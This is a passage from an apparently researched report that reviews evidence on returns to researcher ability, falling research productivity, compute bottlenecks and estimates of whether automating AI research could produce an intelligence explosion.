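Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, had already found that differences in ability within the top 1% helped to predict who would earn doctorates, patents and tenure at leading universities. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, studied 2,409 participants and found that the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores at age 13 helped to predict the field in which they later did creative work.

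*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on two cohorts identified as mathematically gifted at about age 13. Four decades later, they had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents between them, but only 4.1% of the participants had tenure at a major research university. High ability at 13 made a research career more likely, but most participants went into other work.

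### Finnish inventors

Finland has data on a much wider range of ability, at least for men, because its armed forces test the IQ of conscripts. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, linked the test results to European patent records and information about the men's parents. They used visuospatial IQ (reasoning about shapes), which they consider the best available indicator of innate ability.

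Men at the very top of the IQ distribution were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men in the middle, and the probability rose more steeply towards the top. The effect of IQ remained when the researchers compared brothers close in age, who share much of their upbringing. They estimated that if everyone had an IQ in the top tenth, the probability of becoming an inventor would rise by 183% and that of becoming a doctor by 86%, while that of becoming a lawyer would not change.

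Agarwal and Gaule nevertheless call the Finnish correlation relatively weak. Both descriptions can be right, because inventors are rare. Suppose that one in 200 men of average IQ becomes an inventor, compared with one in 40 men with the highest IQs. The men in the second group are then five times as likely to invent something, but 39 out of 40 of them never do, so IQ is a poor predictor of who will. The Finnish study's main weakness is its use of patents, since some patents cover trivial improvements and some researchers, such as mathematicians, rarely patent what they discover.

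### Does intelligence stop helping above some level?

The threshold hypothesis holds that intelligence contributes to creativity only up to a point. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* gives the usual threshold as an IQ of 120, which about 9% of people exceed. If the hypothesis were true of scientific discovery, making AI systems smarter than a competent scientist might bring few additional ideas.

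Psychologists often credit the threshold hypothesis to J. P. Guilford, but Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, point out that he rejected it. Guilford thought that high intelligence was almost necessary for creativity but did not guarantee it. On a graph, people's scores would fill a triangle, with intelligent people at every level of creativity and less intelligent people only near the bottom. Average creativity would still rise with intelligence, and Guilford looked for a break in that trend but found none.

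Later researchers mostly tested the hypothesis with divergent-thinking tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an umbrella. Weiss and colleagues list nine studies, which disagree about whether there is a threshold and where it lies.

| Participants | Method | Threshold (IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 360 students | Scatterplots | None |
| 88 college students | Correlations in two IQ groups | None |
| 1,328 students | Correlations and factor analysis | None |
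| 1,070 students | Factor analysis | None |
| 496 preschool children | Correlations in two IQ groups | 120 |
| 352 young adults | Correlations in two IQ groups | 120 |
| 297 adults | Segmented regression | 85 to 120 |
| 921 students | Regression and factor analysis | 115 to 120 |
| 568 students | Segmented regression | 109 to 117 |

Segmented regression fits straight lines to different IQ ranges to find where the slope changes. Factor analysis here checks whether the creativity scores have the same structure at different levels of ability. In the study of 297 adults, the threshold depended on how the researchers scored the ideas. They found no threshold for the creative achievements that participants reported from their own lives.

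Splitting people into two IQ groups can also create the appearance of a threshold. If creativity rises with IQ at the same rate at every IQ level, and the correlation across the whole population is 0.27, the correlation among people above 120 will be only about 0.11, because their IQs vary much less. Researchers running a small study could easily mistake that for no relationship.

Weiss and colleagues reanalysed data on 456 Austrian adolescents and young adults and on 438 adults, using three methods that do not require splitting the sample. They found no threshold and recommended abandoning the idea of one. But only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second had IQs above 120, too few to rule out a moderate flattening.

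Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, had far more data from the upper range. They tested 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, whose average IQ was almost 120, and counted how many uses each could think of for a common object. The best-fitting break in the relationship between IQ and number of ideas was at 102, and there was no significant break at 120. Ten more IQ points went with about one more idea below 102 and about 0.3 more above it. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, a study of Chinese children, also reports a weaker link above its breakpoint.

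Even the break at 102 is uncertain. A single straight line fits the Hong Kong data almost as well, and the best-fitting breakpoint fell from about 110 among children under ten to about 95 in the late teens. Few people of below-average IQ had joined the programme the students came from, so the steep part of the curve is based on a small share of the sample.

In any case, listing uses for a newspaper is very different from making a discovery. The precocious-youth study is more relevant because its participants were in the top 1%, which begins at an IQ of around 135. If intelligence stopped helping at 120, test scores within that group should not have predicted patents and publications, but they did. The Finnish curve is also steepest where it should be flat under the threshold hypothesis. Among humans, then, the evidence favours the solving claim up to the top of the range.

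### Training and opportunity

None of these studies isolates intelligence, though. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from innate ability or practice. They found that participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Poorer universities and more pressing financial needs may explain much of this gap, although some participants from low-income countries may have trained harder for the contest or cared less about mathematics.

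*When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) matched 363 precocious children who had skipped a school year with 657 similar children who had not. Those who skipped were more likely to earn advanced degrees in science and technology and to publish in those fields. An early start may have helped them, but schools may also have moved up the children with the most drive, a difference that matching on test scores would not fully remove.

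In *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a 2016 draft, Aghion and colleagues found that a master's degree or doctorate in science had a much larger effect on the chance of inventing than any other variable. Education accounted for 81.7% of the variation they could explain, and IQ for 16.8%. The second figure understates the role of IQ, because IQ was also the best predictor of how much education a man received.

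Ability and opportunity also reinforced each other. Aghion and colleagues estimated that if sons of the poorest fathers had instead had fathers near the top of the income distribution, the chance of inventing would rise more than three times as much for a son with a top IQ as for one with an average IQ. For AI systems, the closest equivalents of family income are probably computing power and access to experiments. If these interact with ability in a similar way, a company that makes its systems smarter without giving them more of either will get only part of the benefit.

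### One person's output and a field's pace

More able researchers may publish more partly because they are first to find results that others would soon have found. Suppose three teams are trying to prove the same theorem and would succeed after 10, 12 and 14 months. The fastest team publishes the proof and gets all the credit. A study of individual output would count this as a whole discovery by that team, even though the field would have had the theorem only two months later without it. The long record of simultaneous discoveries suggests that such races are common.

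But comparisons between individuals can also miss a real acceleration. If all three teams became twice as fast, the theorem would arrive after five months instead of ten, but the same team would still win and the shares of the credit would not change. This case is closer to the one fast-takeoff arguments describe, since a company that develops a better AI researcher can use it throughout its research.

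In the 2019 working-paper version of *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule credited exceptionally talented people with "an irreplaceable ability to create new ideas". In the published abstract they call them "especially capable" instead, but they still conclude that other mathematicians could not easily replace these people's lost work. Their data do not test this claim, because the data show who wrote each paper, not how long the field would have waited for it without that author. The claim is most plausible for work at the level of a Fields Medal, which very few people can do.

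Agarwal and Gaule also mention that talented researchers may help their colleagues by teaching them, or hurt them by taking jobs they would otherwise have had. They cite research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after talented Russian mathematicians arrived following the collapse of the Soviet Union. The field can gain from such an influx even if many of its existing members publish less.

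The Finnish estimate shows roughly how a general rise in ability might affect a field. A 183% increase would mean 2.83 times as many inventors. In Jones's equation with $\lambda = 0.6$, duplication reduces this to about 1.87 times as much progress, so the next doubling of technology would take 54% of the time it would have taken without the extra inventors. But with $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. After a single rise in ability, the second doubling would therefore take 76% of the original time and the third 107%. In practice, a growing field may also have to recruit less able people, which would lower its average ability. The gaps would keep shrinking only if ability kept rising, and no study of human researchers has observed that.

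### Beyond the human range

Everyone in these studies has a brain of roughly the same size and design, so the results cover only a narrow range of possible abilities. Extending the trend to machines far above that range is guesswork. Returns to ability could flatten just beyond the best human mathematicians, or they could keep getting steeper, as the Finnish curve does near the top.

Test scores may also be a weaker guide to research ability in machines. Agarwal and Gaule note that Olympiad problems have known solutions and must be solved quickly, whereas research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. Students who do well at the Olympiad are usually good at that too, which is presumably why their scores predict a career in research. An AI system trained on a huge number of contest problems might get a perfect score without being any better at choosing a problem worth solving. This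 again raises Hanson's question about general and particular abilities, which a correlation found among people cannot answer for machines.

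## Research productivity across science and industry

Economists study how much harder problems become as a field advances by comparing the field's total research effort with the speed of its progress. Studies of individual researchers can't show this, because they compare people who face the same open problems at the same time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicines, individual firms and the United States economy. (Most models of an intelligence explosion use Jones's growth equation.) In case after case, research effort had risen steeply and research productivity had fallen.

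### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues divide a field's growth rate by the number of researchers behind it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

The effective number of researchers is usually research spending divided by the average pay of men with university degrees, not a head count. If average pay is $50,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 200 researchers, whether the money goes to scientists or microscopes. A chemist who earns three times the average counts as three researchers.

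Figures for the whole economy could be misleading, because growing economies also make more kinds of product. Firms might spread a larger research workforce over more products without putting more people on each one. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined single products, such as corn seed, where this problem does not arise.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time per step, compared with the start |
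|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | about the same |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 2.3 times as long |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 0.8 times as long |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 times as long |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 1.8 times as long |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. For drugs, a step is one newly approved active ingredient. For the rest, it is a fixed percentage gain in transistors per chip, crop yield or total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital).

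Chips are the clearest case in which research effort rose but the time per discovery did not. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971, but the industry was also doing 18 times as much research a year. With a workforce of the 1971 size, the 2014 doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. Bloom and colleagues found that effort per discovery rose in every field they studied. The time between discoveries lengthened in some fields and shortened in others.

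Similar falls in research productivity can also mean very different increases in difficulty. For chips, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last. In the US economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while overall productivity doubled fewer than two times. In Jones's equation without duplication, this makes $\beta$ about 3.1, so each doubling takes roughly 8.6 times as much work as the one before.

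Even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate seen in chips, the time between doublings of the technology would shrink if each doubling also doubled the research workforce. At the rate seen in the whole economy, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. A general finding that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't settle whether self-improvement would accelerate, because that depends on how quickly they get harder to find in AI research.

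There is little doubt about the basic pattern of falling research productivity. A 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, mentioned on the science and economics blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate for the OECD, the economist Matt Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show, although people argue fiercely about how to interpret them.

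### Is a constant percentage the right unit?

Bloom and colleagues treat a 2% gain as the same amount of progress whether the starting level is high or low. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of their paper, questions this benchmark. If each idea adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, percentage growth will slow even if ideas keep arriving at the same rate.

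American corn farmers, for example, harvested about 55 bushels per acre in 1960 and 168 in 2015, an average gain of about two bushels a year. Two bushels was almost 4% of the yield at the start and little more than 1% at the end. Progress slowed considerably in percentage terms, but each additional bushel took about as long as the one before.

The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity also grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If he is right, economists have been expecting too much from research. But research effort still rose, whichever unit is used to measure growth. The US economy's productivity a little more than tripled over the period in the table, so measuring its gains in absolute units reduces the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 12-fold. For corn, the fall shrinks from 52-fold to about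 27-fold.

Research productivity in chips has fallen when measured by percentage growth, but it has risen enormously when measured by transistors added per researcher, because each doubling now adds billions of transistors instead of thousands. Bloom and colleagues' percentage measure seems better here, because computer users usually need many times more computing power to do something noticeably new. As with the Elo scale in chess, the data alone cannot determine which unit is right.

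Economic growth is also an indirect measure of discovery. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might instead be harder to sell. If an engineer invents a cheaper way to build houses but building codes forbid it, the discovery adds nothing to productivity. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms for 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. Patents are a doubtful measure too, but the finding is a good reason to give the chip figures more weight than the economy-wide figures, because a transistor count does not depend on who buys the chip.

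### Why discoveries take more effort

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that extra research effort no longer speeds up science as it used to. The problems may have become harder, or the way research is done may have become less effective, and it is premature to choose between these explanations without investigating. The distinction matters for AI because harder problems would slow AI researchers too, while the flaws in how humans do research might not affect them.

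The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has a list of the discoveries that remain. Drug research shows that many other causes could produce the same pattern. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They attributed much of the decline to what they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. For instance, a new ulcer drug has to improve on old ones that work well and cost very little, just as a new song would struggle if the Beatles' songs were free. They also blamed stricter regulators. Greater intelligence might help a company design a better ulcer drug, but it would not by itself shorten the trials that regulators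 require.

Another explanation is that new researchers have more to learn, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calls the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he reasoned that if knowledge accumulates, inventors must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists must work in larger teams. American patent records fitted these predictions. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields.

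Longer training can explain only a small part of the fall in productivity. An inventor who starts a 40-year career five years late loses an eighth of it, whereas productivity across the whole economy fell 41-fold. A much larger effect would have to come from specialisation, for example if nobody on a team understands enough of the problem to see the solution. An AI company can train one system in many fields and then copy it. The burden of knowledge is therefore a limitation of human researchers that AI might largely remove.

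Duplicated research could make ideas look harder to find than they are. Several chip companies may each pay to develop a similar manufacturing process, and Bloom and colleagues count all of that spending as research effort. In Jones's equation with $\lambda = 0.6$, eighteen times as much effort has the effect of only about 5.7 times as much. The rest of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity would then come from overlap between researchers, not from harder problems. The long record of simultaneous discoveries shows that overlap is common but doesn't show how large $\lambda$ is. AI systems doing research might coordinate better than rival companies, but copies of one system might tend to have the same ideas.

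### More researchers, but less able ones

The average researcher may also have become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that average ability among American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The number of researchers rose more than sixfold over the period, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people most suited to research were already doing it in 1960, this expansion had to draw in less suited people.

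Ekerdt and Wu infer ability mainly from pay. In surveys of American graduates, people who left research earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work were less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers also became more unequal as the profession grew, as one would expect if it was taking in a wider range of ability. Most of the estimated decline in average ability comes from the expansion of universities. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which slightly offset the decline.

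A 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu adds more direct evidence. They compared two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later generation, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 42% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustments for year, technology and team size. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the later inventors may have been just as able but hampered by the growing burden of knowledge.

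Their finding also affects how to read Bloom and colleagues' figures, because dividing research spending by average pay does not correct for a fall in ability. Suppose a laboratory employs ten researchers at $100,000 each, then hires ten more who are half as productive and earn $50,000 each. It now spends $1.5 million a year at an average pay of $75,000, so the method counts 20 researchers, although their combined research ability equals that of only 15 of the original ones. According to a later abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, the decline in research productivity is half of what earlier work had documented once one adjusts for ability.

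The decline in researchers' average ability is separate from duplication because it depends on the share of people who do research, not their number. It stops when that share stops rising, whereas duplication would continue if the population and the research workforce both doubled. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the decline transitional, while the added difficulty of finding new ideas persists.

The correction for ability is large enough to matter for models of self-improvement. With a plain head count of researchers, Ekerdt and Wu's figures for 1960 to 2017 give $\beta = 1.8$. Adjusting for ability makes the long-run growth rate that such models predict 1.85 times as high. Because this rate is inversely proportional to $\beta$, the adjustment lowers $\beta$ to about 1. Each doubling of technology then takes about twice as much work as the last, instead of three and a half times as much. If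 every doubling also doubled the workforce, the time between doublings would stay about the same with the adjustment, but would grow by about 74% each time without it. A modest error in measuring researchers can therefore change whether progress slows down in these models. The example is not a forecast for AI, because better technology in the economy at large does not double the number of researchers.

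An AI company that adds researchers by running more copies of a system would not face this kind of dilution, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first. So the human record probably understates how useful adding researchers would be for AI. The record is less clear on how much abler researchers would help. Ekerdt and Wu assume in their model that someone with twice the ability does the work of two people. Ability is worth more than that if some discoveries are possible only for exceptional minds, and less if experiments are the main constraint.

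### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Some researchers have looked for a slowdown in the kind of discovery scientists make. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. Their index compares three groups of later papers:

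$$\text{disruptiveness} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If these are 8, 2 and 10, the score is 0.3. Scores range from –1 to 1.

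Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Scores for patents fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010. Many readers thought this confirmed that science was running out of big ideas.

Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the reported decline to missing references in the databases. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can share them, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect disruptiveness score of 1. Such gaps are more common among older papers. As records improved, fewer papers received a false perfect score, and the average fell. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they adjust for papers without references.

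The objection is serious enough to make the estimated size of the decline unreliable, even if some decline is real. An average score is also a poor measure of the time between important discoveries. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant over the decades. The average could have fallen because researchers published far more ordinary work alongside them. Taken at face value, that result agrees with the chip data, since major discoveries kept arriving at about the same rate while total effort grew.

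### Computing power and performance

If AI systems do research, computing power becomes part of the research effort, so it matters how much additional computing has improved results in the past. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They estimated that growth in computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each. But computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains in performance. For example, if the first unit of improvement requires ten times the original computing power, the second requires a hundred times the original and the third a thousand times.

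Weather models show how this can happen. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the width, depth and height of each box gives eight times as many, and the model also has to calculate their state twice as often, so the total work is sixteen times as great. Chaos also limits how much further ahead a finer model can usefully forecast.

Thorstad uses results from chess and Go as part of his evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. They are good evidence that doubling computing power does not double performance on every scale. But they are less discouraging for fast-takeoff arguments than they look, because the rating scales are logarithmic. Computing power and programming methods improved during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

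A better method can end a long stall in research, as happened with protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In a contest held every two years, the best entries for the hardest proteins scored around 40 out of 100 for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised the best score to nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. Both used a great deal of computing power, but the jump depended on new ways of using it. A forecast based on computing power alone would have missed the jump. Fast-takeoff arguments rely on discoveries of this kind.

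### Effort rose, but intelligence did not

In all these data, the main growth was in the number of researchers, their spending and the power of their computers. Nobody has observed a field whose researchers became steadily more intelligent. Ekerdt and Wu find only one large change in ability, a decline. Chip designers used ever faster computers, which their own industry produced, but the time per doubling didn't shrink.

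Bloom and colleagues find that doubling chip capacity became 18 times as hard, measured in years of human work. A more intelligent researcher might also find the later doubling 18 times as hard as the earlier one. But if her advantage over people is greatest on the hardest problems, it might be only five times as hard for her. If most of the extra work is building and testing hardware, her intelligence would make much less difference. The record is consistent with all of these possibilities because it contains only human researchers.

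## Estimates of returns and bottlenecks in AI research

Unlike better chips or seeds, better AI systems might design their successors. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of software efficiency would take less time than the last as long as the returns ratio, $r$, was above 1. Several economists and AI researchers have estimated $r$ from the record of AI research, and their central estimates are mostly above 1. But even if $r$ is high, extra researchers might not stay useful without extra computing power for their experiments.

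### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds in a year, efficiency has tripled, or doubled about 1.6 times. If the number of researchers doubled over the same year, $r$ is about 1.6.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating returns to research. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Erdil and his colleagues found it possible that returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion, but their evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Eth and Davidson used rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science to judge that $r$ is probably above 1, and measured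 effort by the number of human researchers in each area. They concluded that the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more chips.

In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ for three fields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on these figures.

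Chan and colleagues project the pace of progress using the average of the three fields, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.4. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and that no other bottleneck appears. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

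This calculation depends on an odd value of $\lambda$, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, as if researchers helped each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. Whitfill and Wu's model allows no value above 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.6 and $r$ were still 1.4, $\beta$ would be about 0.43, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. The same returns ratio can therefore produce quite different speeds. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI systems take over the research.

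### What could bias the estimates

AI companies added computing power while they were adding researchers, so an estimate that counts only researchers may attribute to them progress that came from computing power. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold, counting only researchers gives an $r$ of 1.6. But if researchers account for a third of research spending and computing power for the rest, total effort grows about 2.8-fold and $r$ is only 1.07.

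Some software improvements also bring large gains only when a developer has a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains at smaller scales. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such improvements worth making, and $r$ would be lower than the historical record suggests.

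Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pretraining and miss improvements from later training and better scaffolding. They also treat progress as equivalent to adding more equally good researchers, although a few exceptional researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. Counting authors can bias the estimates in either direction. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it used, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error biases the result if the number of people left out or wrongly included grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

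Another problem is that existing estimates of $r$ measure efficiency by the compute needed to train AI systems, while running a larger AI workforce on the same chips requires systems that need less compute to run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research has equal returns on both measures.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical about an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that they find AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

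That conclusion is compatible with an $r$ above 1, since even in Chan and colleagues' optimistic calculation, a team of constant size would take about twice as long for each doubling of efficiency as for the last. The rise in resources needed per unit of progress may also come partly from how the unit is defined. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Each additional point therefore needs about 17% more computing power than the last, even if researchers' ideas don't get worse. Garicano and Imas's finding makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out.

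### The part of research that people still have to do

All these estimates of $r$ concern the case where AI systems can do all of AI research. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2019 what happens to growth if machines can do only part of the inventing. New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website about research on innovation, explains their result with a series of technological steps, each of which takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. The first step takes a century, the second 20 years, the third four years, and the fourth less than one.

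Now suppose that people must still do 1% of the work and that the number of people stays the same. If robots finish the other 99% instantly, the next step takes a year instead of a century. But the human part doubles with every step, so the steps after that take 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years.

Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automating invention leads to ever-faster growth only if the automation is complete. If the remaining human tasks are important enough, growth is steady at best. In the example, growth would be steady if the number of inventors doubled with each step, or if robots took over half of the remaining human work each time. But this result concerns the long run, and a process that eventually stalls can still begin with a large burst of progress. The first seven steps in the example take 127 years in total, while the same people would need 12,700 years without robots.

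In AI research, the remaining human work might be choosing projects or checking that results are real. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

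### Can more researchers make up for less computing power?

Labour would probably be abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

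Twenty million researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. (In Tadepalli's model, $\sigma$ measures the same thing between research tasks.) It is the percentage change in a cost-minimising company's ratio of computing power to researchers when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, the company will use four times as much computing power per researcher at $\sigma = 2$, about 1.4 times as much at $\sigma = 0.5$, and the same amount at $\sigma = 0$.

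The usual equation for combining the two into effective research effort, $F$, is

$$F = \left(\gamma C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $C$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ (gamma) sets the weight on computing power. If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and only labour grows, the equation gives the following results.

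| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a software-driven explosion at different values of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $r$ must exceed 1, as usual. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. With a labour share of one-third, returns ratios of 1.2 to 1.9 give products of only 0.4 to 0.6, so the time between discoveries grows. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu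 find fairly implausible.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. For each year they collected the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in training. They then examined how the ratio of computing power to staff had changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages:

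$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing power}} + \text{constant}$$

This gave $\sigma = 2.58$, with a standard error of 0.34. Companies had responded to cheaper computing power by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that labour and computing power can readily replace each other.

But improving a very large model may require very large experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of "frontier experiments", those near the size of the largest current models. With the same 27 observations, they estimated $\sigma$ at –0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

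A simplified example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and a company uses a hundred times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has led to a hundredfold change in computing power per researcher, so $\sigma$ is 2. But suppose the company's largest models now also take a hundred times as much computing power. A frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher has the same number of them. The relative price of experiments has changed tenfold while the number per researcher has not changed, so $\sigma$ is 0.

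There is some evidence against each version. Adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct. The frontier version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two estimates may define research differently. The study is useful for showing which factors matter, but it covers too few companies and years to be strong evidence about the value of $\sigma$.

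The disagreement also affects one of Eth and Davidson's replies to the computing-power objection. They point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. In the frontier version this doesn't help, because researchers also use those algorithms to build more advanced systems, which experiments then have to match.

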